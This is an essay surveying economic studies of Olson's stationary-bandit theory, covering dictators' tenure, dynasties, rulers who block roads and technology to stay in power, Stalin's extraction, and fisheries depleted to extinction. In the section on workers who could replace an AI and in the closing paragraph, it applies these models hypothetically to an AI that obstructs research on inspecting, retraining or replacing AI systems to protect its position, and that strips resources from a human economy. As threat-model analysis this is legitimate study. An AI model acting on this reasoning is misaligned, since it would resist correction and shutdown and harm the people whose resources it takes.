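If the hope of founding a dynasty lengthens a ruler's horizon, as Olson argued, monarchs should protect property better than other dictators do. *Property rights in dictatorships* (Knutsen and Fjelde 2013) compared monarchies with military regimes, one-party states and autocracies that allow several parties, from 1984 to 2007. It found that monarchies protected property relatively well, even compared with democracies. The paper's explanation is partly Olson's, but it adds that courtiers in a monarchy have a good idea who will belong to the elite after the king dies, so they have less reason to grab what they can now. Military dictators have more reason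 to hurry, since they last an average of three years in office, against eight for the heads of single-party states, according to figures cited in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev 2014).

But the kings still ruling in 1984 were a biased sample of kings. Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran had all overthrown theirs by then. Several of the remaining monarchs, such as those of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Brunei, had enough oil income to support themselves without seizing private property.

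In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) studied 197 countries from 1874 to 2004. They called a leader hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also been head of state, as 6.4% of leaders were. Hereditary leaders stayed in office for an average of 11.5 years, and other leaders for 5. Where courts and legislatures put strong limits on the leader, the economy grew at about 2% a year whether the leader was hereditary or not. Where the limits were weaker, growth was still about 2% under hereditary leaders but only 0.89% under the rest. These are raw averages, but they report that the pattern also holds across a range of fuller statistical models.

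This seems to support Olson, but their explanation differs from his. In their model, an inner circle chooses each ruler and lets the ruler's child inherit only if the parent has governed well, which gives the ruler a reason to do so. A king whose son was certain to succeed him would have no such reason, yet Olson would expect that king to govern best. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, because under both, rulers who hope to pass power to their children should govern better.

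With a larger sample and a different measure, the effect of tenure itself reverses. Guillén (2018), in *Symbolic Unity, Dynastic Continuity, and Countervailing Power*, used data on 137 countries from 1900 to 2010 and a 0-to-1 index of people's right to own, inherit and sell private property. Comparing each country with itself over time, he found that in republics each extra year under the same chief executive went with a score 0.0026 lower. Over ten years that comes to 0.026, about a tenth of the standard deviation (the usual spread between cases). In monarchies the drop was less than half as large.

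Most of that cushion came from constitutional monarchies such as Sweden, where the king is a figurehead and the prime minister governs. In those countries, Guillén mostly counted the prime minister's years in office. His result may well show that a figurehead makes politics steadier, but we can learn little from it about a king who lives on his subjects' taxes.

Longer tenure helped property rights in the 1996 study and hurt them in the 2018 study, but the two samples differ in an important way. Communist states had some of the longest-serving and most secure rulers of the twentieth century, and they abolished much private property as a matter of policy. Clague and colleagues left most of these states out, while Guillén's data include Russia and Poland. He also estimated the effect of tenure for dictators and elected leaders together, and he counted years directly instead of taking logarithms,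 which gives thirty-year rulers far more influence on the result. If property becomes safer during a dictator's first decade and less safe during his third, both studies would be right about the part of the reign that weighs most in their figures.

### Rulers who expect to lose power

Other economists have argued that turnover among rulers can be good for property. Polishchuk and Syunyaev cite Besley and Ghatak (2010) as finding that property tends to be less secure where governments change less often, and Besley and Kudamatsu (2008) as finding that successful autocracies replace their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones.

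Their own explanation begins with a ruler who owns hotels and mines. Once he leaves office, he will need courts that protect owners from the government. If legal changes take time to have effect, he may want to strengthen the courts now, even if that somewhat disadvantages him, so that they work when he needs them.

In the formal model, two groups take turns in power. Let π be the probability that the group now ruling will be out of power when its rules take effect, and w the share of the country's productive assets that it owns. If the group values income by its logarithm, a common way to represent caution about risk, it does best by letting owners keep the fraction π / (1 − w) of their income, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a group that owns 20% of the assets lets owners keep a quarter of their income if it has a 20% chance of being out of power, half if the chance is 40%, and nothing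 if the chance is zero.

So a perfectly stationary bandit is the worst kind in this model, the reverse of Olson's conclusion. The results differ because the model leaves out investment. Each mine yields the same income however much the rulers take, so they don't need to limit their take to keep production up, as Olson's bandit does. The model adds a second motive for restraint, and a real ruler could have both.

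Polishchuk and Syunyaev then looked at 110 countries from 2000 to 2009. They measured turnover as the share of key officeholders who left each year, averaged over the previous twenty years. This is closer to the yearly risk of being replaced than one ruler's years in office would be. Across all countries, they found no clear linear relation between turnover and the security of property. Among less democratic countries with high inequality, which they took as a sign of a rich elite, higher turnover went with safer property. An extra 8 percentage points of turnover a year raised the property score by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation.

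This appears to contradict Olson, since a higher hazard should shorten rulers' time horizons. But the result rests on only 23 countries, and "less democratic" here includes any that scored below 8 out of 10 for democracy, so some of these rulers were hardly dictators. The paper also uses a ruler's years in office as another stand-in for the elite's wealth, on the ground that long-serving rulers have had time to get rich, whereas the 1996 study uses years in office to represent a long time horizon.

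### Long reigns and old dictators

Other studies have examined whether the benefits of long rule run out. In *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth*, Grier and Munger (2006) examined growth in 134 countries from 1950 to 2003, this time including the communist states. They measured the age of the political system, which can outlast many leaders. In dictatorships, annual growth rose with the system's age for about 35 years, reaching roughly 1.2 percentage points above that of a new dictatorship. It then fell, and the gain was gone by about 70 years. Growth in democracies started almost a percentage point higher than in dictatorships and rose slowly for a century.

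Leaving out countries one at a time hardly changed the rise and fall. But the curve isn't based on comparing each country with itself over time, because many never changed systems. It therefore mixes the effect of age with whatever else distinguished countries whose dictatorships lasted for decades.

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, argued that a dictator's own long tenure does harm. They expected dictators to become more corrupt the longer they held office, with slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions as a result. They suggested that the cause might be Olson's own mechanism, since a dictator's horizon shrinks with old age. The published article (2014), which covers Africa and the Middle East from 1960 to 2009, instead attributes the decline to bad information and the effect of power on a dictator's character. A poor final decade fits either account,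 so it is not strong evidence against the theory of horizons.

Years served and years expected rise together in most data, but a dictator's age can in principle separate them, because as he gets old his years served go up while his years left go down. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) built a model around this in *No Country for Old Men*, which was published in a journal in 2022. In the model, a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign, so growth slows when death or overthrow comes closer. They report support for this in data on dictators from 116 countries, after allowing for fixed differences between countries, years and individual dictators.

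Olson's theory predicts this, and controlling for differences between dictators removes the worry that some were better at the job. These controls also make the test demanding. Every dictator gets one year older each year, so the controls absorb any steady effect of age and leave only effects that speed up or slow down as he ages. Old men may also govern badly because they are tired or ill. Clague and colleagues had doubted that age mattered much, because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five more years, and a coup was usually the bigger danger.

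### Years served are not years expected

Most of these tests depend on the assumption that a ruler who has lasted a long time expects to last a long time more. But under the constant hazard described earlier, his years in power give him no reason to expect that.

The falling rate of coups does not settle the matter, because a simple sorting process can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all new dictators are clumsy and face a 40% chance of losing power every year, and the other half are skillful and face a 5% chance. The average risk is 22.5% in the first year. By the sixth year most of the clumsy ones have gone and it is about 8%, and by the eleventh it is close to 5%. No individual dictator has become safer, and if each knows his own odds, his time horizon hasn't changed.

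Clague and colleagues raised this problem themselves and tried to address it by adding each autocrat's eventual total of years in power to the calculation, as a stand-in for skill. Years served so far were still associated with better scores on five of the six measures, although only three of these links were significant, down from five. The eventual total had no significant effect on any measure. They took this as a sign that skill did not explain their main result.

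The same finding also poses a problem for the theory. Imagine two dictators who have each served five years, one of whom will fall next month while the other will rule for twenty more years. If dictators have any sense of their own prospects, the second should protect property better, but the estimates show no clear sign of this. Perhaps dictators can't foresee their own fall, but in that case years served may affect property protection through something other than the ruler's expectations about the future.

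### Rulers who govern well may last longer

The other main fault is that causation can run backward, from economic performance to tenure. *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman 2012) found that faster growth improves a leader's odds of survival in the short run. Besley and Reynal-Querol found that hereditary rule is more likely to end after poor growth, so bad dynasties drop out of the data early. This can create a link between tenure and safe property even if no ruler thinks about the future. For example, if equal numbers of cautious and greedy rulers take power, and 10% of the cautious and 30% of the greedy fall each year, nearly four fifths of those left after five years are cautious.

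Clague and colleagues argued that the bias is probably in the opposite direction. A dictator stays in power by paying soldiers and allies, so an insecure dictator who plunders may last longer as a result, which would make long horizons look less beneficial than they are. This is plausible for some dictators, but it conflicts with Grossman and Noh's model, in which restraint helps a ruler survive.

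Their statistical checks don't settle the question either. They tried replacing this year's tenure with last year's or next year's, and neither explained property rights clearly better than the other. But tenure rises by exactly one each year until the ruler changes, so this check has little power to show whether long tenure or secure property rights came first. They also pointed out that voters should reward good policy at least as much as armies do, yet tenure mattered less among elected leaders. This argument is better, but many democracies limit how long a leader may serve, which weakens the link between performance and tenure.

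The most direct approach was to predict each autocrat's tenure from two things his own policies could not have changed, his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted. These explained only 12% of the differences in tenure. When predicted tenure replaced actual tenure, longer tenure was associated with significantly lower inflation, but also with significantly less contract-intensive money, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The other four results were too imprecise to be significant.

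After allowing for both faults, the firmest result is that property in the same country is somewhat less safe under a new dictator than under one who has settled in, at least outside the communist world. A short horizon would explain this, but so would the disorder that often brings a new dictator to power, since a coup leads people to withdraw their savings from banks whatever the new ruler intends.

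The evidence on heirs and old age is more directly about time horizons, because both can change a ruler's expected stake in the future separately from his years in office. It agrees with Olson on both, but it comes from only a few studies, and the dynasties in them are partly the ones that governed well enough to survive. None of this work gives much support to the idea that property keeps getting safer the longer a ruler stays in power, and several studies suggest that it eventually becomes less safe, for reasons that need not involve his time horizon.

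To isolate the effect of time horizons, researchers would need to study plunderers whose prospects of staying in power changed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how they had governed. This later happened to armed groups in the villages of eastern Congo.

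## 2001 to 2006: Why a ruler secure in office may still harm the economy

Olson argued that a secure ruler wants a productive country and that his subjects gain when he gets one. Between 2001 and 2006, economists disputed both claims. Some argued that a settled ruler can leave people worse off than bandits would. Others argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time has more to fear from economic growth, because it can strengthen those who want to remove him. Tyler Cowen doubted that the most notorious stationary bandits of the twentieth century were seeking revenue at all.

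### Worse than bandits

In *Power and Prosperity*, Olson wrote that the gains from ending anarchy are so great that "everyone can become better off", but this outcome isn't guaranteed. *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) describes a ruler who taxes for his own ends and leaves both output and popular welfare lower than they would be under anarchy or organized banditry.

A secure ruler can still leave his subjects worse off, partly because he chooses public goods for the revenue they bring him. Suppose the people of a remote valley produce 100, and the ruler's collectors can reach only enough farms to take 30. If he builds a road, output rises to 110, but the collectors can now take 50, so the villagers keep 60 instead of 70. A longer reign doesn't help them, because a ruler who expects to stay in power longer has more reason to build the road.

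The best reply came from Herschel Grossman, who had earlier modeled kleptocracy with Noh. *Make us a king* (Grossman 2002) models people who choose between producing and stealing. Under anarchy, each producer guards his own crop and ignores that guarding also discourages other people from becoming thieves. A king can make everyone guard enough that nobody bothers to steal. He taxes as much as he can for the benefit of a ruling elite, but if he taxes too heavily, producers turn to theft, which he can't tax. So when thieves are very effective, the king is more useful but also has to be more careful not to overtax.

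The parameter θ measures how effective thieves are. Under anarchy there are θ thieves for every producer. The table gives the results of Grossman's formulas for three values of θ, as percentages of what a full-time producer could make in complete safety.

| θ | Share of people who steal under anarchy | What a producer consumes under anarchy | What a producer consumes under the king |
|---|---|---|---|
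| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 89% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

Producers do better under the king than under anarchy only once θ passes about 3, when more than three quarters of the population would otherwise live by theft. Total output is higher under the king once that share passes about 38%, but at that point the elite takes more than the whole gain.

Grossman's model therefore supports Olson's claim for very severe anarchies but not for milder ones. In some respects the model makes the king look worse than he might be, because it leaves out public goods unrelated to theft and the chance that producers depose him. It also leaves out wars between kings. According to Grossman's summary, Moselle and Polak found that producers gain only if the state's power to hurt bandits is neither too small nor too large, because a weak ruler can't stop the bandits and little prevents a very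 strong one from plundering in their place.

There is little evidence on stateless societies. In a 2001 review of Olson's book, Robert Higgs pointed to Somalia, where a United Nations report found only about half the territory peaceful in 1999, after most of a decade with no national government.

### When a longer horizon reduces investment

Olson's claim about time horizons could be true even if the subjects gained nothing, so none of this bears on it. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) challenged that claim directly. Roads and other infrastructure raise output, but they also make it easier for people outside the ruling group to organize and take power. A ruler who sees this has to weigh the extra revenue against the greater risk of losing power.

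Suppose a road would add 10 to the ruler's revenue but raise his chance of losing office by 3 percentage points. If holding office is worth 200 to him, his expected loss from the added risk is 6, so he builds the road. If a longer expected tenure makes office worth 500, his expected loss is 15, and he refuses. He builds the road only if office is worth less than about 333.

Suppose a ruler collects 40 a year and discounts the future at 5% a year. If he has a 16% chance of being replaced each year, he expects about six more years in power, office is worth 200 to him, and he builds the road. He doesn't build it if the chance is 3.4%, when he expects about 29 more years and office is worth 500.

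In Robinson's model, the ruling group stops spending on infrastructure when

s · Y′(g) = 1 + β · p′(g) · (value of holding power − value of being out of power)

Here s is the group's share of output, g is its spending on infrastructure, and Y′(g) is the output that one more unit of spending adds. β is the discount factor, and p′(g) is how much that unit raises the chance of losing power. Without the last term, this is McGuire and Olson's rule for public goods. The last term makes the group spend less on infrastructure. It is larger for a more patient group, because β appears in it directly and because such a group values staying in power more.

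An encompassing interest can also give a group a reason to refuse roads. A group that takes a larger share of output gains more from each road, but it also loses more if it is overthrown. Olson's logic holds without complication only while the group's share is too small for outsiders to bother seizing power. Mines and oil wells strengthen the reason to refuse, since they raise the value of office whether or not there are any roads. An educated workforce has the opposite effect, because it makes a road more productive, so the group gives up more by refusing it.

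Robinson's examples include rulers who neglected roads or chose not to build them. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, came to control about 85% of its economy, which gave him a highly encompassing interest in it. Yet he avoided building roads that would have connected villages to the rest of the country. Zaire had some 90,000 miles of road at independence, and about 6,000 survived under Mobutu, who thought infrastructure would help his opponents. In Haiti, the network shrank from 500 miles to 370 during the first decade of the Duvalier dynasty. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon refused to pave the road between the country's two largest cities.

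These cases don't settle whether secure rulers harm the economy. Robinson chose several of them because they were famous disasters, and a ruler who plunders because he expects to fall will also let the roads decay. Robinson argues that the Duvaliers and the Somozas of Nicaragua felt secure for long periods, but admits that a dynasty can last for decades while expecting to lose power. The better evidence is historians' reports that rulers refused or neglected roads because they feared what people would do with them.

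If Robinson is right, the statistical studies of tenure also have a problem. A dictator may be secure *because* he has kept the country poor and disconnected, so his low risk of being replaced is weak evidence of the risk he would face if he let the country develop.

### Roads that last

Robinson's basic model assumes that infrastructure lasts only one period. Real roads raise revenue for years, and a ruler with a long horizon collects more of it. This is the best objection to the worked example, and Robinson accepted part of it. When he let public capital carry over to the next period, patience gave the ruler a reason to invest as well as a reason not to. Robinson treated which reason was stronger as an empirical question.

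The answer depends on how long the danger lasts compared with the revenue. The table uses the same two rulers, who collect 40 a year before the road is built.

| What the road does | Ruler whose office is worth 200 | Ruler whose office is worth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 once and 3 points of risk once | Gains 10, loses 6, builds | Gains 10, loses 15, refuses |
| Adds 10 every year and 3 points of risk once | Gains 50, loses about 8, builds | Gains 125, loses about 19, builds |
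| Adds 10 every year and 3 points of risk every year | Office becomes worth 219, builds | Office becomes worth 461, refuses |

In the middle row, Olson's prediction holds again. If the road also cost 60 to build, only the ruler with the longer horizon would pay for it. But rebels could also use the road every year, and in that case the secure ruler would again refuse to build it. Durable investment therefore weakens Robinson's objection without removing it.

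Another reply is that growth may protect a ruler, as Grossman and Noh assumed and Treisman found for the short run. It could protect him at first and endanger him later. A good harvest makes people content this year, but a generation that has learned to read and moved to the city may oppose him twenty years later.

A threatened ruler can also buy people off instead of blocking growth. South Korea and Taiwan faced a serious communist threat, and their governments redistributed land while pursuing good economic policies. Robinson points out that this required fairly little sacrifice from them, because they could hand out land they had taken from the Japanese.

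### Partly secure is worse than fully secure

Robinson returned to the problem with Daron Acemoglu in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They used the term "political replacement effect" for a ruler's fear that new technology or better institutions will remove him from power, and found that this fear is strongest when his hold on power is neither very weak nor very strong.

In one of their explanations for the danger, a ruler who has been in power for a while knows which regions are likely to revolt and keeps his troops there. Industrialization creates new winners and losers in places he can't predict, so he has to spread the same troops across the whole country. New technology may also enrich his rivals or call for talents he doesn't have.

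In the model, citizens replace the ruler if they expect to do better under someone else. His advantage over a challenger is μ. If he allows an improvement, he stays in power with probability 0.5 + μ. If he blocks it, the probability is 0.5 + γμ − (α − 1), where α is the factor by which the improvement multiplies output and γ measures how much safer he is when nothing changes. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens resent the missed improvement. Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. He allows the improvement if α times his chance of staying in power after allowing it is at least as large as his chance after blocking it.

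For an improvement that raises output by 10%, with γ equal to 3, the results are as follows.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he allows it | Chance of survival if he blocks it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | allows it |
| 0.15 | 65% | 85% | blocks it |
| 0.30 | 80% | 100% | blocks it |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | allows it |

A weak ruler has to deliver growth or lose office, while a deeply entrenched one can withstand the disruption that development brings. A ruler in between is safe as long as nothing changes, so he tries to prevent change. Olson's argument that a secure ruler will encourage development therefore holds only if the ruler's security would outlast that development.

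The discount factor doesn't affect the ruler's choice of whether to block new technology. New technology lasts forever in the model and the disturbance happens once, so patience raises the value of both options by the same proportion. When Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed yearly income from land, patience matters again, but their formula implies that a more patient ruler blocks less, because revenue from technology grows and the land income doesn't. This is the opposite of Robinson's earlier result. Rulers may block growth to stay in power in both this model and Robinson's earlier one, but whether long horizons discourage investment depends on the details of the model.

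Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to interpret the nineteenth century. British landowners had a secure place in the House of Lords and did not resist industry. Monarchs and nobles in Russia and Austria-Hungary had more to lose and felt less safe, and they opposed even railways. According to Robinson's paper, Russia had 501 kilometers of track by 1850 and Britain had 9,797. The Russian rulers had reason to fear industrialization, which later helped bring about the 1905 revolution.

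Acemoglu and Robinson call such interpretations "necessarily speculative". Nobody measured how entrenched each elite was, and inferring it from whether the country industrialized would make the argument circular. Britain also differed from Russia in many other ways, including a parliament that limited what its rulers could take.

Foreign enemies can give a ruler a reason to develop the economy, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Russia's rulers became much more supportive of industry after losing the Crimean War. But rivalry between rulers also does harm, and a long horizon can increase it. Skaperdas points out that a ruler who conquers territory gets its revenue for years afterward, so patient rulers have more reason to fight. In his model of competing rulers, when new rulers can enter freely and fighting is effective enough, half the population produces, an eighth serves as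 guards and three eighths as warriors. Output is then no higher than under anarchy.

### What Stalin and Mao wanted

All of these rulers still want income, even when they give some up to keep their positions. Cowen questioned this in an older review, which he quoted in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power "or perhaps something even more ...". He added that a stationary bandit has so much at stake that he may fight liberalization harder than a roving one would, which is close to Robinson's argument.

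In *Power and Prosperity*, Olson had described Stalin as an exceptionally skillful tax collector. Stalin nationalized industry, so its receipts went to the state, which should have ruined people's incentive to work. According to Olson, Stalin avoided this by paying very little for ordinary work and comparatively well for extra work.

Suppose a worker produces 10 an hour for ten hours. A flat tax of 62% brings the state 62 and leaves the worker 3.8 from each further hour. Now suppose the state pays the worker only 20 for the first eight hours, which produce 80, and takes a tenth of everything after that. The state still collects 62 and the worker still earns 38, but the worker now keeps 9 from each further hour and so has a much stronger reason to work longer. In this way Stalin could take more than Olson's usual autocrat without reducing output as much as an equally high flat tax would have.

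The Soviet archives, which opened after 1991, support much of this. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, Gregory and Harrison (2005) used them to conclude that Stalin aimed to maximize the economy's surplus (output minus consumption) and looked far enough ahead to put investment first unless war was close. Between 1928 and 1937, output doubled and investment quadrupled.

Stalin also watched for the point at which squeezing people harder would no longer raise output. He had consumer goods sent to cities where productivity was falling, and the Politburo, the party's top committee, cut investment in 1933 and 1937. Gregory and Harrison attribute the cuts partly to fear of provoking the workers. Yet millions starved in the famine of 1932 and 1933. A ruler can care a lot about output and still let people die, either because he miscalculates or because he values them only for what he can extract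 from them.

Cowen's objection is stronger for the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. Gregory and Harrison report no substantial evidence that Stalin launched it to solve economic problems. His aim was political, to remove people he thought might side with an enemy in a war. If the theory also counts this as protecting future revenue, it can explain both feeding workers and killing them, so it doesn't predict much unless it specifies beforehand how much output a ruler would give up for a little more safety.

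Olson's account of Mao doesn't answer Cowen. Olson argued that the Cultural Revolution broke up the interest groups that held back other communist economies, and so cleared the way for Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Even if it did, that effect doesn't show that Mao was trying to raise revenue. The political scientist David Woodruff, reviewing the book in 2001, also disputed the facts. Olson's theory implies that China should afterward have had less inflation and overinvestment than the Soviet Union under Brezhnev, but Woodruff noted that it had more.

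Olson's argument about interest groups is also hard to reconcile with his praise of long reigns. Rose-Ackerman (2003), in *Was Mancur a Maoist?*, pointed out that Olson had once valued instability for upsetting entrenched interests and later valued the stability of a single autocrat. Murrell and Olson (1991), in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, had offered a way to connect the two views. In their account, the dictator's encompassing interest produces fast growth at first, but over time his subordinates learn to collude and hide information from him. The economy may then decline under a secure ruler because he no longer knows what is happening in it.

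### The workers who could replace an AI

A dependent AI would face a version of Robinson's problem. The people who keep it running could also shut it down, retrain it or build its successor. A new data center might give the AI more computing time but also let its developers train a replacement. An AI that expected to keep its position for a long time would have more to lose, and it might turn down the data center for the same reason the ruler with 29 years ahead of him turned down the road.

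The AI could favor better power plants and healthier workers while obstructing research on how to inspect or retrain AI systems, or the construction of chip factories outside its control, so it would not need to keep people poor in every respect. It is unclear whether it could separate useful skills from threatening ones, because an engineer who can repair a computing cluster can usually also turn it off. Mobutu had a similar problem with roads, since he could not build one that only loyal people could use.

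Acemoglu and Robinson's result suggests that the risk of such obstruction would be greatest at intermediate levels of control. An AI that people could easily replace would have to be useful to survive, and one that nobody could replace would not need to hold people back to protect itself. An AI that was secure only while its developers' methods stayed the same would have reason to keep people working but stop them from learning how to replace it.

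## 2006: Fishing fleets as roving bandits, and when an owner exhausts its own stock

Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) applied Olson's idea to the sea in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*. They argued that exploitation can deplete marine stocks faster than regulators can respond. Their roving bandits were long-distance fleets and buyers. According to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, such fleets and buyers have no local connection with what they take, and therefore no incentive to conserve it.

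### From Japan to Maine

One of their cases was the sea urchin, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. After Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, importers turned to increasingly distant coasts. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues reproduce the sequence in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. Korea came next, followed by Washington and Oregon, Baja California, California, Chile, Alaska and British Columbia, Russia, and finally Maine and Atlantic Canada. These booms overlapped. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Groundwork to develop large-scale production techniques has been completed* reports that Chile's harvest grew rapidly from 1974 to 1981 and then began to decline.

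The boom reached Maine in 1987. Urchins were extremely abundant there because fishing had removed the large fish that ate them. Harvesters landed 1.4 million pounds that year and about 42 million in 1993. By 2009 the catch had fallen to 1.45 million. *Over the Brink* (Hunter 2022) reports that it was about 0.84 million in the 2021–22 season and that surveys showed no sign of recovery.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale within the state. Harvesting began near Portland, where the first buyers were, and moved east from county to county as urchins ran out. Divers told Johnson and colleagues that individual underwater ledges were depleted in much the same way.

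Maine's fisheries department proposed restrictions in 1990 and again in 1992, but it had no estimate of the stock, and the industry didn't support them. The state stopped issuing new licenses in 1994, a year after the peak. Berkes and colleagues observed that a new export market almost always surprises managers, and that a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem.

However, only the buyers moved from country to country. Maine divers and boat crews harvested the urchins, and most of them would still live on that coast after the urchins were gone. They had little reason to hold back, because another diver could take whatever they left. This is the problem of several thieves in one valley. Hunter adds that people in the trade believed the Japanese market would never last, so an urchin saved for later might be worth nothing. Lobstermen were glad to see fewer urchins, which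 filled their traps. The case fits Olson's theory, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from short horizons and how much from competition.

Sea cucumbers, which also sell mainly in Asia, have a similar history. Anderson, Flemming and colleagues (2011), in *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries*, found that new fisheries expanded five to six times faster in 1990 than in 1960 and were increasingly far from Asia. Overfishing had reduced the population in 81% of the fisheries they assessed.

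A falling catch does not necessarily mean plunder, because even a careful owner would remove some of the surplus that builds up before fishing begins. World urchin landings fell by a quarter between 1995 and 1998, from 120,306 tonnes to 90,257. In *Status and management of world sea urchin fisheries*, Andrew, Agatsuma and colleagues (2002) thought that overfishing was the likely cause in Japan, Chile, Maine, California and Washington. But they warned that few fisheries had formal assessments, and that some declines might only reflect the removal of this surplus.

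Berkes and colleagues recommended property rights that "align individual self-interest with the long-term health of the resource". Maine's lobster fishery, where groups of lobstermen defend informal territories, gives this idea some support. Robert Steneck, one of the fifteen researchers, praised the lobstermen's conservation ethic. In Olson's terms, the remedy is to turn roving bandits into stationary ones. But a mathematician had shown more than thirty years earlier that this remedy sometimes fails.

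### An owner who sells the last whale

The mathematician Colin Clark examined a sole owner who faces no competition and wants to make as much money as possible in two 1973 articles, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*. He found that such an owner may do best by harvesting a population to extinction.

Until he read Clark's work, the journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers had nearly wiped out the animals their living depended on. Clark's explanation, in Cherfas's words, was that "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

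The simplest version assumes that harvesting costs nothing and that each unit of the stock sells for 1, now or later. Let x be the size of the stock and K its capacity, the largest population the habitat can support. Each year the stock grows by

g · x(1 − x/K)

where g is the growth rate of a very small population. Growth slows as the animals crowd each other, and stops at K.

Suppose the stock starts at K. The owner sells everything above some level x at once, and from then on takes each year's growth, which keeps the stock at x. The present value of this plan is

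K − x + g · x(1 − x/K) / ρ

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, which equals 1 divided by the discount factor, minus 1. It includes both impatience and the replacement hazard.

If the owner leaves one more unit in the water, he gives up 1 today. In return, every later harvest is larger by g(1 − 2x/K), which is worth g(1 − 2x/K)/ρ today. He should keep selling until the two are equal, so that g(1 − 2x/K) = ρ. Solving for the share of capacity he keeps gives

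x/K = (1 − ρ/g) / 2

When ρ is as large as g or larger, this is zero or negative, and he sells the whole stock.

Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* gives a maximum growth rate of about 10% a year for blue whales. With a capacity of 1,000 units, an owner would get the following.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Share of capacity kept | Value of the best plan | Value of selling everything at once |
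|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 25% | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| 10% or more | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even an owner with a discount rate close to zero keeps the stock at only about half its full size, because it grows by the largest amount each year at that size. So an owner can "preserve the base" and still remove most of it.

Even a fairly secure owner may choose to hunt his whales to extinction. If his rate of time preference is 5% and nobody can replace him, he keeps a quarter of the whales. If he instead has about a 4.5% chance of being replaced each year, he will last another 22 years on average, but his discount rate rises to 10% and he kills all the whales.

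The ruler in the first example of taxing and seizing was slightly less secure, with a hazard of 5%, but he still did far better by taxing. Taxing brought him 20 a year, while seizing would have brought him 100 once. A whale population, by contrast, never yields more than a tenth of itself in a year. If whales could grow at 50% a year, an owner with a discount rate of 10% would keep the stock at 40% of capacity, because waiting would earn him more even though his horizon was no longer.

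### How harvesting costs protect the last animals

Whales become harder to find as they become rarer, which gives the owner another reason to leave some alive. For this case, Struben quotes Clark's condition that extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum growth rate.

The factor of two can arise because whales become more expensive to catch as they grow scarce. Suppose the cost of catching one rises linearly as the stock shrinks, from zero when the stock is full to the full sale price for the last whale. Each whale left in the sea then produces young and also makes the others cheaper to catch. The owner's rule becomes x/K = (2 − ρ/g)/3, which reaches zero when ρ is twice g.

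If scarce whales cost more to catch than they sell for, an owner who wants only profit will leave the last ones alone. Suppose the cost per whale doubles each time the stock halves, and equals the price when the stock is at a tenth of capacity. Below that point every catch loses money, so the owner stops before reaching it, however impatient he is.

| Discount rate, with g = 10% | Kept if harvesting is free | Kept if the last whale just breaks even | Kept if catches lose money below a tenth of capacity |
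|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 60% | 47% |
| 5% | 25% | 50% | 37% |
| 10% | none | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | none | none | 16% |

At low discount rates, the owner keeps more in the third column than in the fourth because catching whales from a half-full stock costs more in the third column's example.

Economists have disagreed about how often extinction would be profitable. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, criticized a model in which an owner could profit from exterminating a slow-growing species. He showed that the result depended on special assumptions about harvesting, and that under an assumption made earlier by the economist Gordon, even a species with very low growth should survive. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, modeled a harvest whose benefit is not proportional to the amount taken.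 In their model, an owner whose interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential should exterminate the species only if the stock is already small.

Costs give less protection to animals that gather in clusters. Hunter points out that urchin divers can keep up a high catch rate as long as they find a cluster, even as the number of clusters shrinks.

A remnant may also fail to recover. When divers clear a ledge of urchins, kelp grows back and shelters crabs, which eat the young urchins that settle there. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a population's growth rate is highest when the population is smallest. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered a species that dies out below some minimum number. If the stock starts out small enough, the owner does best to finish it off, whatever the discount rate.

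A human economy probably has such minimums too. A tenth of a power grid, with a tenth of the engineers, would not grow ten times as easily as the whole, and might not work at all. So even a patient agent that had stripped most of an economy might find the rest hardly worth keeping.

### When the resources can grow faster elsewhere

A whaler's discount rate can come from what his money would earn elsewhere, rather than from impatience or fear. Cherfas describes a whaler who hunts until there is no profit left and then puts the money into another resource, such as tropical timber. If the money can earn 12% a year elsewhere and the whale population can grow by no more than 10%, even a patient and secure owner gains by selling all the whales, provided the harvest is cheap. In the formula, the return on the best alternative replaces ρ.

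An AI could face the same comparison. Suppose steel and electricity grow by 3% a year when people use them, and by 30% in factories and data centers that work for the AI. After ten years, one unit has become 1.3 units in the first case and 13.8 in the second. An AI that wants as many resources as possible in the distant future then has a reason to take them from people now, and a more patient AI has a stronger reason, because the gap widens every year. Thompson's model of a superintelligence has its own threshold between taxing and stealing, but Clark's comparison already shows that an AI with secure tenure might still liquidate a human economy.

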